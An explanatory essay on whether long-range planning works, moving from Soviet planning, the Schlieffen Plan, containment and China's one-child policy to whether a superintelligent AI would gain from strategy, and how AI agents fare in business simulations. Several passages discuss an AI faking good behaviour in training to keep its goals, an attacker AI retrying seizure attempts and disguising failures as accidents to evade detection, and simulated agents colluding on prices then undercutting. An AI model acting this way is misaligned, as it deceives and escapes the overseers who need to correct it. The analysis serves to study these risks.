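Planners also have to decide what the economy is for. *Application of Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Economic Planning* raised the possibility that a program could balance production faster than a market or a planning office. Cottrell and Cockshott suggested that planners might use neural networks to compare options without converting everything into prices, noting that a butterfly's nervous system weighs effort against nectar without arithmetic. But a butterfly has only its own needs to satisfy, while Shalizi's planners have to decide how many towels to give up for more nappies, and citizens disagree about millions of such choices. A more intelligent planner might predict what each citizen would choose, but it would still have to decide whose wishes counted most.

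New products are the hardest case for planners. Lange himself observed that people wanted television sets only after someone had created a television industry, so planners could not have inferred that demand from earlier prices. Planners could instead try many products on a small scale and expand the ones that sold, as competing firms do. They would also have to close the factories whose products failed, which Soviet leaders rarely did while ministers were defending their own industries.

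## What does the record of grand strategy show?

Soviet planners could give orders to most of the people their plans depended on, but a government can't command its foreign rivals, who often gain by making its plans fail. Many governments still try to look decades ahead through grand strategy, a state's long-range plan for using military, economic and diplomatic means to achieve its ends. Classics of Strategy finds a fair amount of scepticism in Lawrence Freedman's history of strategy, and adds that Hal Brands agrees that grand strategy is extremely difficult but thinks states must still attempt it.

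### Objections to strategy

In *Is Strategy an Illusion?*, Betts (2000) considers ten reasons to think that plans for using military force to reach political goals cannot work. One is that people mistake luck for skill. When Winston Churchill decided to fight on in 1940, he hoped that bombing, a blockade and revolts in occupied Europe would bring Germany down. They did not, and Britain ended up on the winning side largely because Germany attacked the Soviet Union and then declared war on the United States. Betts answers that we should judge such a decision by the odds and the stakes as they looked at the time.

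Another objection is that war is too disorderly for results to follow plans. Betts replies that disorder is common but not total. If it were total, nobody could give a reason for preferring one plan to another. Other objections are that leaders misread foreign opponents, that armies follow their own routines, and that democracies compromise between two plans and get the benefits of neither. A government might send enough troops to join a war but too few to win it. Betts's remedy is to keep plans simple and leave room for mistakes. He still concludes that any particular strategy has weak prospects at best, though strategy can work in some circumstances.

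Jervis (1997) argues in *System Effects* that good intentions and careful planning so often go wrong because, in a connected world, every action has side effects that nobody can avoid or fully predict. Monteiro (2012) sums up the book as "we can never do merely one thing" in *We Can Never Study Merely One Thing*.

The German navy is a good example. From 1898 Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz built a battle fleet large enough to make war with Germany very costly for Britain. According to Stein (2021), in *Pre-war Military Planning (Germany)*, he expected this to force the British to accept Germany's ambitions abroad, but it did the opposite. If Germany builds n ships and Britain replies to each with r of its own, Germany's position changes by

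n × (1 − r).

If Germany builds ten new ships, it gains five if r is 0.5 and loses six if r is 1.6. An economist's review of Jervis's book *System Effects* objects that such reversals are not new, because economists routinely calculate how indirect effects can outweigh direct ones. *The Complexity of System Effects* adds that newer methods can predict sets of likely outcomes. But Tirpitz would have needed to know r in advance, and the British government was free to change it. Britain also settled its colonial disputes with France and Russia, which a count of ships would not have included.

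### The German war plan of 1914

Germany's army had a much more detailed plan than its navy. Alfred von Schlieffen, the chief of the General Staff, wrote it down in December 1905 for his successor. Germany expected to fight France and Russia at once. The army would go around the French border fortresses through Belgium and the Netherlands, destroy the French army about forty days after mobilisation, and then turn east. Schlieffen set a destination for every day of the advance, but nobody worked out the second half, the war against Russia.

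Stein finds that German officers had few great illusions about what a future war would be like. Helmuth von Moltke the Younger, who succeeded Schlieffen, expected a long war and wanted to stockpile supplies for it, but the war ministry blocked him. His accurate forecast therefore did little to prepare Germany for the First World War.

Moltke also revised the plan. He assigned eight new divisions to defend Alsace-Lorraine and left the Netherlands neutral, so that Germany could import goods through it during a blockade. This narrowed the route through Belgium, so the army had to seize the fortress of Liège almost as soon as war began, which left less time for diplomacy. Meanwhile, Russia learned to mobilise faster, which undermined the assumption that Germany could defeat France first.

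The most damaging revision came in 1913, when Moltke cancelled the alternative plan for sending most of the army east. On 1 August 1914 the Kaiser briefly believed that he could avoid war with France and asked Moltke for that eastern deployment. HistoryNet quotes Moltke's reply that "the deployment of millions cannot be improvised". Weapons and Warfare reports that Hermann von Staab, a general who had run the railway division, later disputed this and described a contingency plan. Even if Staab was right, Moltke had little reason to keep the option ready. He had already treated a two-front war as inevitable in a letter written three days before the Kaiser's request (Moltke 1914, in *The Army Intervenes in the Crisis*).

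The offensive failed after six weeks, at the Battle of the Marne. Stein blames poor communication, exhausted troops and a shortage of divisions. Terence Zuber, in *Inventing the Schlieffen Plan*, calculates that going around Paris would have taken 28 more divisions than Germany had in 1914. Many historians reject his larger claim that there never was a Schlieffen Plan. If his count is right, though, Germany had too few troops for the plan to succeed, a problem that better forecasting could have revealed to Moltke but not fixed.

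Detailed planning worked well for the part of the war that Germany controlled. Its railways carried about three million men to the borders in roughly two weeks. After that, each step depended on the one before and on what the enemy did. Suppose a plan has ten such steps, each with a 90% chance of success. The chance that all ten succeed is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%.

If the army can make a second, independent attempt at any failed step, each step has a 99% chance of success and the whole plan about 90%. The timetable left little room for second attempts. France's opening offensive also failed, with terrible losses, but the French then moved troops by rail to defend Paris while the Germans were advancing on foot.

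### Kennan's forecast and four decades of containment

The American plan for dealing with the Soviet Union was much looser. George Kennan, a diplomat in Moscow, sent Washington a long telegram in February 1946 and published an anonymous article, *The Sources of Soviet Conduct*, in July 1947. He advised the United States to contain Soviet expansion patiently and wait for internal weaknesses to change the Soviet system.

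| What Kennan expected | What happened |
|---|---|
| Soviet leaders would usually retreat from firm resistance | They ended the Berlin blockade in 1949 and removed their missiles from Cuba in 1962 |
| The struggle to succeed Stalin might shake the system | The party survived his death in 1953 |
| If the party lost its unity, the country could become weak overnight | This happened between 1989 and 1991 |
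| Containment would lead to the break-up or gradual mellowing of Soviet power | Both had happened by the end of 1991 |
| Ten to fifteen years of containment might be enough to produce major strains | The system lasted another 44 years |

Kennan's forecast is impressive, although "break-up or mellowing" covers many possible outcomes. He saw what might destroy the Soviet Union but did not know when that might happen. A government could still use the forecast, because his advice was the same whether the collapse came in 1960 or 1990.

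Events are a poorer test of Kennan's advice, because American governments often departed from it. He wanted to rely mainly on economic and political pressure and to defend a few centres of industry. He helped design the Marshall Plan, which paid for European recovery, but he opposed the hydrogen bomb, doubted the need for the NATO alliance and later criticised the Vietnam War. In 1950 NSC 68, a government paper, called for a huge military build-up. President Truman hesitated over the cost until North Korea invaded the South that June, and military spending then roughly tripled. Later presidents shared an aim but did not follow one plan, and they alternated between confronting the Soviet Union and negotiating with it.

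Some of the success was luck. Three elderly Soviet leaders died in less than three years before the party chose Mikhail Gorbachev in 1985, and his reforms weakened its control. The price of oil, a major Soviet export, collapsed soon afterwards. Above all, the two sides avoided nuclear war. If the risk was 1% a year, the chance of surviving 44 years was

0.99⁴⁴ ≈ 64%,

so an outcome without a nuclear war would be likely even if the policy was dangerous.

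### China's one-child policy

In 1980, China's leaders set a target of fewer than 1.2 billion people by 2000. They relied partly on Song Jian, a missile scientist who applied control theory to population. His team projected that China would have more than four billion people by 2080 if women went on having three children each.

A rough calculation gives a similar answer. A population needs about 2.1 children per woman to replace itself, so with three children per woman, each generation is 3 ÷ 2.1, or 1.43, times as large as the one before. A century contains about 3.7 generations, so the population grows almost fourfold (1.43^3.7). With 1.5 children per woman, it shrinks by more than two-thirds. Song's mathematics was sound, but his result depended almost entirely on how many children he assumed each woman would have.

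That assumption was already out of date. Chinese women had an average of 5.8 children in 1970 and about 2.7 in 1979, before the one-child policy began. Martin Whyte, Wang Feng and Yong Cai, in *Challenging Myths About China's One-Child Policy* (2015), therefore reject the official claim that the policy prevented 400 million births. Thailand's birth rate also fell steeply without a one-child limit. Daniel Goodkind disagreed in 2017, estimating that China would have had at least 360 million more people without the birth restrictions it had imposed since 1970. His figure includes the effect of the 1970s campaigns, so the dispute is partly about which policy caused the reduction.

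China had about 1.27 billion people in 2000, within 6% of the target. Getting that close was easier because most of those people were already alive in 1980. The policy did enormous harm. Officials forced many women to have abortions, and doctors sterilised about 20 million people in 1983 alone. Many families wanted a son, and by the mid-2000s there were about 120 newborn boys for every 100 girls.

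China's leaders partly foresaw that the population would age. Their open letter of September 1980 said that ageing would not start for at least forty years, and that a different policy would be possible in thirty. The government allowed many rural couples a second child from 1984, and ended the one-child limit in 2016. Births rose briefly, then fell from about 18 million in 2016 to 9.5 million in 2024, and the population has been shrinking since 2022. The government had acted as if it could raise the birth rate again. Even if it had succeeded, the additional children could not have started work for about twenty years.

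Made in China 2025, which the Chinese government announced in 2015, also had foreign opponents. It aimed for Chinese suppliers to provide 70% of core components and materials in key industries within ten years. A plan for the car industry set a target of three million electric and plug-in hybrid vehicles a year by 2025, and the industry sold nearly 13 million in 2024. But China fell well short of its goals for computer chips. In a 2025 study for the US Chamber of Commerce, the research firm Rhodium Group judged the overall results mixed. The published targets had alarmed the United States, which imposed tariffs in 2018 and restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from 2022. Chinese officials largely stopped mentioning the name. Subsidies that began in 2009 may explain much of the programme's success with cars, so it is hard to say how much the plan itself added.

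### Strategies that nobody planned

The management scholar Henry Mintzberg argued that organisations often discover their strategies by acting. He called a strategy emergent if an organisation's decisions form a consistent pattern that no one intended. In 1959, for example, Honda sent managers to Los Angeles to sell its larger motorcycles. These broke down on long American roads, but people kept asking about the small bikes the managers rode on errands. Honda sold those instead and came to dominate the market.

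Consultants writing for the British government in 1975 attributed Honda's success to a strategy of cutting costs through mass production. Richard Pascale later interviewed Honda's managers, who described luck and improvisation. Both accounts contain some truth, since Honda could take advantage of its luck only because it already made excellent small motorcycles cheaply.

In *Emergent Strategy and Grand Strategy* (2017), Ionut Popescu argued that American presidents since Truman have often succeeded by learning and adapting rather than by following a long-term design. Containment partly fits his argument. The Marshall Plan responded to Europe's economic crisis of 1947, and the military build-up went ahead because North Korea invaded South Korea in 1950, which Washington had not expected.

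The evidence for adaptation is suggestive, but a historian can describe almost any success as adaptation. Improvisation has also failed, as when the United States went into Vietnam step by step, responding to each setback with more troops. Learning from events helps only if leaders are willing to conclude that the aim itself is mistaken.

### Testing claims about accidents

If small accidents decide great events, no planner can foresee those events far ahead. In June 1914 Archduke Franz Ferdinand's driver took a wrong turn in Sarajevo and stopped close to Gavrilo Princip, who shot the archduke. Austria-Hungary used the murder as a reason to attack Serbia, and a general war followed within weeks. Nobody can rerun 1914 without the wrong turn, but some claims about what would have happened are easier to defend than others. In 1996 Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin proposed that a historian making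 such a claim should change as little of the actual history as possible, spell out each link in the causal chain, support the links with well-tested generalisations, and look for other evidence that the claim implies.

To judge whether an event was decisive, we can ask whether something else would have produced the same result. In September 1914 the French found a map on a dead German officer showing that the German army was turning east of Paris. The discovery was probably not decisive, because French airmen soon saw the turn too. It is harder to find a substitute for the Sarajevo murder. Europe had come through several crises in the previous decade without a general war, so it might have come through another. But German generals expected to lose any chance of victory by 1917, which gave them a reason to fight soon. Someone who thinks war was inevitable has to explain why it would still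 have come before 1917, or why Germany would have fought later.

Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken tested the effect of accidents statistically in *Hit or Miss?* (2009) by comparing assassination attempts that killed a national leader with attempts that narrowly failed, on the assumption that chance largely decides whether a bullet hits. Of 251 serious attempts since 1875, 59 killed the leader. Countries were about 13 percentage points more likely to move towards democracy if an autocrat died than if he survived. The effects on war were less clear. Whether a bullet hits can therefore change a country's politics, but this result is an average and cannot show what would have happened if Franz Ferdinand had survived at Sarajevo.

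### Too few cases

Knowing the outcome also distorts the evidence. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students how likely various outcomes were. Afterwards, when students believed an event had happened, they tended to remember giving it a higher probability than they actually had. Historians can avoid part of this problem by using documents from the time. But they are still more likely to study Kennan's telegram than the forecasts of diplomats who turned out to be wrong, and a state that planned badly enough may not have survived to leave many records.

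Even unbiased records would contain too few cases to show whether long-range planning works. Suppose it raises a state's chance of reaching its main goals from 50% to 60%, a valuable advantage. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference by the usual statistical standard, researchers would need nearly 400 states that planned and as many that did not. They would also need to agree on what counts as a plan and as success. There have been far fewer comparable great powers than that, and they influenced one another.

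Nobody measured how intelligent the strategists were. Chess players have ratings based on hundreds of games, but Otto von Bismarck, who united Germany in 1871, fought only a few wars and negotiated only a few treaties. Historians call him brilliant largely because those went well, so his success is not independent evidence that brilliance produces success.

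## Does unpredictability narrow or widen a smarter strategist's advantage?

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), Barak and Edelman accept that AI systems will surpass people in many technical and creative fields. But they think the world is too unpredictable for even a very intelligent system to gain much from elaborate long-range strategies, which they call "three-dimensional chess". They add that the essay fits Barak's views more closely than Edelman's. Their argument uses intelligence scores from the Swedish army, which tested most Swedish men born between 1951 and 1980, usually at 18. Many of these men later ran companies.

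### An AI chief executive or an AI adviser

Their argument runs roughly as follows.

1. The further ahead a decision reaches, the less it gains from better information processing.
2. Running a company or a country consists largely of decisions that reach far ahead.
3. The people in charge will have AI systems for shorter-range work, such as engineering and analysis.
4. Therefore an AI system that plans for the long term will have no great advantage over them.

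Barak and Edelman imagine two competing firms, one run entirely by AI and the other by a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers. An adviser can justify a proposal by its effect on something the chief executive can check, as when selling a product at a loss increases market share. An AI chief executive's best strategy might have no such justification. Similarly, a chess program may give up its queen because it has a good answer to every reply, and the only full explanation is an enormous list of moves. Barak and Edelman doubt that such strategies would work in business, or that a board would trust them.

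They support the first premise with forecasts of the weather and the economy. Past the forecast horizon, the best forecaster does no better than the historical average, which anyone can look up. But a better forecaster's lead can grow before it disappears. Almost everyone can forecast tomorrow well. In the Good Judgment Project, only the superforecasters still clearly beat chance a year ahead. A smarter planner loses its lead only past its own horizon, which may be well beyond everyone else's.

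The second premise depends on how we classify jobs. A commenter on the essay points out that scientists also pursue long-term programmes. Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture, a problem about three-dimensional shapes, long before Grigori Perelman completed the proof. Many chief executives, by contrast, worry mainly about the next quarter. Leaders who can revise a strategy also don't have to foresee all its results.

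Chess casts some doubt on the third premise. In the 1990s and 2000s, a person working with a chess program could consistently beat a program playing alone. Barak and Edelman note that no major tournament for such teams seems to have taken place since the program AlphaZero appeared, presumably because the human had nothing left to add. If the same happened in business, a human chief executive might keep the title while AI made the decisions. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?* describes an interview in which Arvind Narayanan seems to foresee chief executives leaving most or all of their big decisions to AI. Such a firm would differ little from one run by AI, except that a person could still overrule the AI.

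*AI will change the world but won’t take it over* also leaves out dangers that require little long-range planning. A commenter on the Alignment Forum copy gives the example of a system that performs well in training so that training will not change its goals.

### Swedish chief executives and doctors

The Swedish test gave each man a cognitive score from 1 to 9. The average was about 5, and each point equaled half a standard deviation. Barak and Edelman compare the average scores of several occupations.

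| Occupation | Cognitive score | Standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 |

The chief executives of the larger firms scored lower than doctors but earned three times as much. Barak and Edelman reason that if quick information processing were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scores, about three standard deviations above the mean. They concede that companies might do better with cleverer chief executives, but doubt that firms paying such high salaries would all make the same mistake.

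The table gives a reason for doubt, because chief executives of larger firms scored higher than those of smaller firms, even though their decisions affect more people and often reach further ahead. In *Are CEOs born leaders?*, Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer found the same pattern among 26,000 Swedish chief executives. Their average score rose from 6.02 in the smallest firms to 7.16 in firms with assets above 10 billion kronor (about $1.3 billion), which is close to the 7.49 for doctors and slightly above the 7.11 for engineers.

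The averages also reflect how people enter each occupation. Swedish medical schools select students largely on their school grades, so doctors would have high cognitive scores even if the job needed less intelligence. Boards choose chief executives on many other qualities. The army's psychologists interviewed recruits and rated their maturity, energy and emotional stability. On this scale the chief executives of the largest firms averaged 7.36, well above the doctors' 6.37. Adams and colleagues estimate that the interview score had a weight of 58% in predicting who became a chief executive, compared with 31% for the cognitive score and 12% for height.

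A rough calculation shows how selection on many qualities produces modest cognitive scores. Suppose boards choose the most suitable man in every thousand, and suitability has a correlation of 0.25 with cognitive ability. The chosen men are on average 3.4 standard deviations above the mean in suitability. In cognitive ability they are only

0.25 × 3.4 ≈ 0.85

standard deviations above it, the same as in the table. So very strict selection can produce this average even if intelligence helps every chief executive.

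Barak and Edelman could reply that a correlation of 0.25 is low, and other results from Adams and colleagues support them. Cognitive ability, the interview score and height together explained only about 9% of the differences in chief executives' pay. For every chief executive of a very large firm, more than 100 men with an equally good combination of the three worked in lower management. Firms also did not become more profitable under cleverer chief executives, though Adams and colleagues suggest that struggling firms may seek out abler ones. These results are good evidence that intelligence is not the main difference between human chief executives.

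Comparisons between people are weak evidence about a superintelligence, because human ability varies over a narrow range. When professional cyclists race on nearly identical bicycles, the bicycles explain little about who wins, but someone on a motorbike would beat them all. Within the human range, Adams and colleagues found no sign that the benefit of higher cognitive ability levels off. Chief executives' pay rose almost in a straight line with ability, even among the top 4% of men. Nobody knows whether this trend continues beyond the cleverest people, and pay is only an indirect measure of how well someone plans.

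### Diminishing returns and human progress

Heninger and Johnson's research group, AI Impacts, objects that chaos need not reduce the skill a task requires. When detailed prediction fails, someone still has to discover good rules of thumb and learn when to apply them, which is difficult. The marginal benefit of intelligence falls instead, meaning that each further gain in intelligence improves the result less. AI Impacts thinks Barak and Edelman have shown that a superintelligence's lead may be smaller than people expect, but not that it is close to zero. It also suggests that the Swedish scores could reflect a trade-off between intelligence and other useful qualities, such as charisma.

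Other critics object that the argument from chaos would also rule out further human progress, which few people think is about to end. A defender could reply that people have already found most of the world's regularities, but would also have to show that a planner could not avoid the chaotic systems that obstruct its plans or make them more predictable.

Barak and Edelman give a partial answer by attributing human progress more to shared knowledge than to individual brilliance. The people who made the scientific revolution had much the same brains as hunter-gatherers. They argue that Newton achieved more than Archimedes because he lived later and had more work to build on. This answer accepts that much remains to be discovered, so the dispute becomes who will benefit. People with AI tools can keep up if discoveries spread quickly, but an AI system can stay ahead if it makes discoveries faster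 than others can copy them.

### One contest or a thousand

In a game without chance, even a modest lead in skill can decide nearly every result. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* says its author would bet his life savings that AlphaZero would win 100 games of chess against all the world's grandmasters working together before they won one.

Luck makes the lead matter less. Suppose each side's performance is its skill plus some luck, and the luck follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If the stronger side leads by d in skill, its chance of winning is

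Φ(d ÷ (σ√2)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. With a lead of 1 and luck of 0.3, the stronger side wins 99% of the time. This falls to 76% when the luck is 1, and to 52% when it is 14. Doubling the lead in that last case raises the chance of winning only to 54%. This fits AI Impacts' claim that further intelligence brings a smaller benefit, but still some.

Small advantages accumulate over repeated bets. Suppose a player wins or loses £1 on each bet and has a 52% chance of winning each one.

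| Number of bets | Chance of finishing ahead | Chance of finishing behind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 48% |
| 10 | 43% | 33% |
| 100 | 62% | 31% |
| 1,000 | 89% | 10% |
| 10,000 | over 99.99% | under 0.01% |

In the remaining cases the player breaks even, about a quarter of the time after ten bets. The expected winnings grow in proportion to the number of bets, while the typical effect of luck grows only with its square root. A player with half the advantage, a 51% chance of winning each bet, therefore needs four times as many bets to be equally likely to finish ahead.

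This works only if the bets are independent. If all 1,000 depend on one opinion about interest rates, they amount to little more than a single bet. A correlation of just 0.01 between each pair of results reduces the chance of finishing ahead from 89% to about 65%.

The player must also survive the losses. Someone who stakes everything each time has about one chance in 700 of getting through ten bets. For an even bet with a chance p of winning, the stake that makes a fortune grow fastest in the long run is

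p − (1 − p)

of the player's money, or 4% when p is 52%. The engineer John Kelly published the general rule in 1956. A player who follows it typically a little more than doubles the original fortune over 1,000 bets. A player who stakes 8% each time typically gains nothing, and anyone who stakes more tends to lose money in the long run, despite having the better chance on every bet.

A contest for power may offer very few bets. A government that loses a war for its survival cannot try again, and neither can an AI system whose developers catch it seizing control and shut it down for good. But a planner might first make thousands of small bets in business or politics, and enter the decisive contest with enough money and allies to have much better odds than 52%. This would take time, and rivals who saw the planner growing stronger could unite against it or stop dealing with it.

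### Speed, numbers and calibration

Unpredictability can also increase a stronger side's lead, particularly if the lead comes from speed. In the earlier feedback model, disturbances of up to 1 strike at every step. If old errors stay the same size, a controller whose measurements arrive one step late faces an error of at most 2, and one whose measurements arrive five steps late faces at most 6. If errors also grow by half at every step, these limits rise to 2.5 and 20.8, so the slower controller's largest error is about eight times the faster one's instead of three times. AI Impacts likewise suggests that a superintelligence could beat people at pinball by reacting faster.

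An AI system that can run many copies of itself could also make more attempts at once. Suppose one company launches ten products and another launches 100, and the profit on each varies around the same average with a standard deviation of £1 million. The best of ten typically earns about £1.5 million more than the average product, and the best of 100 about £2.5 million more. If profits are ten times as variable, the gap between the two companies' best products grows from about £1 million to about £10 million. Making more attempts helps only if failures are cheap and the company can recognise and expand a success.

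A strategist may gain even more from good calibration, which means that events it considers 60% likely happen about 60% of the time. Suppose two players each win 52% of their even-money bets, but one of them believes the figure is 60%. If both follow Kelly's rule, the overconfident player stakes 20% of their money on each bet and typically loses about 70% of their starting money after 100 bets. The player who knows the true figure stakes 4% each time and typically gains about 8%.

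Becoming that well calibrated takes a lot of evidence. Telling a 52% chance from a 50% one by the usual statistical standard takes about 5,000 bets. A superintelligence could get that much practice from short-range questions, but not from wars or changes of government. It might therefore be well calibrated about next month's prices but still overconfident about a coup.

### How uncertainty protects defenders

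Another commenter on Barak and Edelman's essay objects that an AI system needs to find only one strategy that people cannot match, so the essay's argument holds only if no such strategy exists. This is a serious problem for defenders if failed attempts have no consequences for the attacker. An attacker who has a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts.

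The odds change if failures can expose the attacker. Suppose defenders detect each failed attempt with probability d and then prevent any more. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that the attacker ever succeeds, however often it tries, is

p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × d).

With p at 1%, this is about 9% if the defenders catch one failure in ten, and 2% if they catch half. Unpredictability helps the defenders, because an attacker that could foresee which attempts would fail would not make them. Defenders can also randomize their own choices so that a more intelligent opponent cannot anticipate them. But an attacker can try to make its failures look like accidents, which lowers d.

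Barak and Edelman argue that AI safety researchers have neglected prevention and deterrence because they expect AI to become too powerful for either to work. They suggest that short-range AI tools could help people build far more software that is mathematically proven to be secure. This would lower p for human attackers as well.

Uncertainty can also deter an attack. If an actor has a 52% chance of winning and gets nothing if it loses, it should attack only if victory is worth more than

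1 ÷ 0.52 ≈ 1.9

times what it already has. A company with a comfortable share of a market may therefore prefer to leave its rivals alone. An AI system that expected its developers to replace it soon would have much less to lose, so the same odds might not deter it.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction

In a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a normal technology, but they also count electricity and the internet as normal, so the label allows that AI may transform society. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams, at forecasting or persuasion, which implies that people can remain nearly as good as AI at strategy.

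*AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that, judging by the history of chess, this prediction may prove badly wrong. AI systems had roughly matched the best human forecasters by September 2026, at least on questions about the next few months, so they have already removed one human advantage. The comparison with chess is imperfect, however, because luck limits how accurate any forecaster can be. If an event really has a 70% chance of happening, even a perfect forecaster will have an average Brier score of 0.21. If the best people score 0.22 on such events, no AI system can improve on them by more than 0.01.

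Whether such an improvement is "meaningful" depends on how often someone can use it. It would hardly matter to a government deciding once whether to go to war, but an investment firm that made thousands of independent decisions a year could get rich from it, as long as its competitors did not have the same system.

Barak and Edelman also doubt that intelligence adds much to persuasion. They point out that an adult who is much more intelligent than a dog still has trouble persuading it to give up a bone. The example supports their view, but it also shows that a more intelligent party can often do without persuasion. The adult can offer the dog a piece of meat in exchange, and already decides where it lives and when it eats.

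## How do AI systems perform when the future is uncertain?

Researchers can test some claims about how much intelligence helps under uncertainty, because AI systems now play games of chance, run simulated shops and argue with people about politics. Games are the easiest of these tests to interpret, since everyone knows the rules and players can start again.

### Poker, Diplomacy and Stratego

Poker players cannot see one another's cards or know which cards will come next. In 2019 Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm tested a program called Pluribus at six-player no-limit Texas hold'em, against professionals who had each won more than $1 million. Over 10,000 hands, it won an average of about $5 a hand in games where the larger of the two compulsory opening bets was $100. Luck matters so much in poker that 10,000 hands would not normally be enough to detect such a small advantage, so they used a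 statistical method that removes much of the luck from the results.

Pluribus played poker without predicting how a hand would end. It first worked out a rough strategy for the whole game by playing against copies of itself. During a hand, it usually searched only a few moves ahead and assumed that each opponent might then follow any of four strategies. It also calculated what it would do with every set of cards it could be holding, and randomised its bets so that they revealed little about the cards it had.

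The board game Diplomacy adds negotiation. Its seven players make private promises and then reveal their moves at the same time, so anyone can break a promise. In 2022 Meta entered a program called Cicero in an anonymous online league. Over 40 games it averaged 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 human opponents. Cicero predicted the other players' moves from the board and their messages, and revised its plan every turn. Wichayaporn Wongkamjan and colleagues concluded in 2024 that Cicero won mainly through better tactics, and that people were still better at deception and persuasion.

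In 2025 Samuel Sokota and colleagues reported a program that plays far better than any human at Stratego, a war game in which each side hides the ranks of its 40 pieces. Training it cost only a few thousand dollars.

### Running a business

Unlike a game program, which can practise on millions of games with the same rules as the real one, a shopkeeper cannot practise on copies of next year. Several research groups have therefore put AI agents (language models that can use tools such as email and databases) in charge of simulated businesses.

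*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave each agent $500 and a vending machine that cost $2 a day to operate. The agent had to find suppliers, order stock and set prices. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did well on average, but its results varied greatly. In one run it told its assistant to restock the machine before the goods had arrived, decided that the business had failed, and tried to contact the FBI about the daily fee it was still paying.

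Later simulations are harder. *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (Han, Qian et al., 2026) put eleven models in charge of a lending company's finances for 132 simulated months, in a simulation called EnterpriseArena. Each month the agent could update the accounts, try to raise money or do nothing. *MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao et al., 2026) simulated an online shop that could sell any of 98,843 real products, where refunds and bad reviews arrived long after the decisions that caused them. *AutoVend* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) gave one agent 20 vending machines in places such as factories and offices. Deliveries took three days, each visit to a machine cost 35 yuan, and the agent never learned how many customers had found their snack sold out.

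| Simulation | Length | Best AI system's average result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vending-Bench | Up to 222 days | $2,218 | $844 (one person) |
| EnterpriseArena | 11 years | $79 million | $152 million (two finance professionals) |
| MerchantBench | 1 year | 59,000 yuan | 218,000 yuan (three beginners); 24,000 yuan (simple rule) |
| AutoVend | 180 days | 309,000 yuan | 211,000 yuan (simple rule) |

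The human comparisons are weak because so few people took part. The two professionals in EnterpriseArena also seem to be the experts who had checked the simulator's results, so they may have known what was coming.

The simple rule in AutoVend beat four of the five AI systems. Part of it comes from a classic problem about a newspaper seller who must decide each morning how many copies to buy. The seller should buy enough to meet demand on this share of days:

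profit lost per missing copy ÷ (profit lost per missing copy + loss per unsold copy).

Suppose a shop buys snacks for £1 each and sells them for £3, and they are worthless once they expire. The shop loses £2 of profit on each sale it misses and £1 on each snack left unsold, so it should stock enough to meet demand on two days in three. It can work out that amount from how much demand usually varies, without predicting tomorrow's sales.

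### Bad luck or lost coherence

In AutoVend, random demand alone did not ruin a sensible policy. When the researchers ran the simple rule three times with different random demand, its result varied by only about 1%. When they ran each AI system three times in the same simulated world, its results varied by at least 11%, and by 46% for Kimi K3, a Chinese model. Three runs are not many, though, and an agent's mistakes can magnify bad luck, so chance may still explain some of the agents' trouble.

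The agents' records show more ordinary errors. One Kimi K3 run ordered 80 more units of a product when it had 2,158 in the warehouse and had sold none for a month. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash paid for a visit to add four items to a machine it had visited the day before. GLM-5.3-Flash tried to distribute more stock than it had, corrected the mistake, and made the same mistake five days later. These are cases of lost coherence, in which an agent stops pursuing its goal consistently or forgets what it has learned.

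MerchantBench agents lost coherence over longer periods. One decided on day 104 that its shop could not recover, and took no action in 355 of the remaining 523 decision periods. Another misremembered day 285 as the last day and stopped adding products. A third wrongly believed that removing weak products would send more customers to the others, and cut its range from 47 products to three. Shi and colleagues found that the human beginners stayed active all year and moved to more expensive products as their cash grew. The simple rule also stayed active but made about a tenth of the beginners' profit, so staying active was not enough by itself.

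A larger memory might not prevent these breakdowns, since Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between them and the moment an agent's working memory filled up. What an agent writes down can still matter. *YC-Bench* (2026) simulates a start-up with some hostile clients and lets the agent see only its last 20 turns, so an agent that doesn't record which clients are hostile will keep making the same costly mistake.

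Changes in the environment mattered more in EnterpriseArena. Only 16% of the AI runs lasted all 132 months, and most of the others ran out of cash between months 40 and 60, when the economy worsened. The agents could not foresee the downturn, but they did not need to know its date to prepare for it. The human professionals built up the company's cash quickly in the first 20 months, to a peak of more than $150 million, ten times what it started with, so they could survive a downturn whenever it came. GPT-5.4, by contrast, did nothing in 99% of months. The agents therefore failed because they did not prepare, although the models Han and colleagues tested are no longer the strongest.

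Lasting to the end of a simulation is weak evidence that an agent managed well. In *RetailBench* (2026), a supermarket simulation, only two models lasted the full period even in their best runs, and both still struggled with pricing, buying and stock control.

### Customers and competitors who react

In 2025 Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs let Anthropic's model Claude run a real shop in a San Francisco office, an experiment called Project Vend. IntuitionLabs reports that the shop lost money at first because of an unscrupulous discount scheme and other errors. Later that year, Wall Street Journal reporters talked another version into giving away most of its stock, including a games console. These losses occurred because customers discovered that the agent gave in to requests and then made more requests, not because demand was random.

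Vending-Bench 2, a harder version of Vending-Bench, adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds, according to Epoch AI. In a competitive version, three AI systems ran rival vending machines for a simulated year and could email each other. According to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182.

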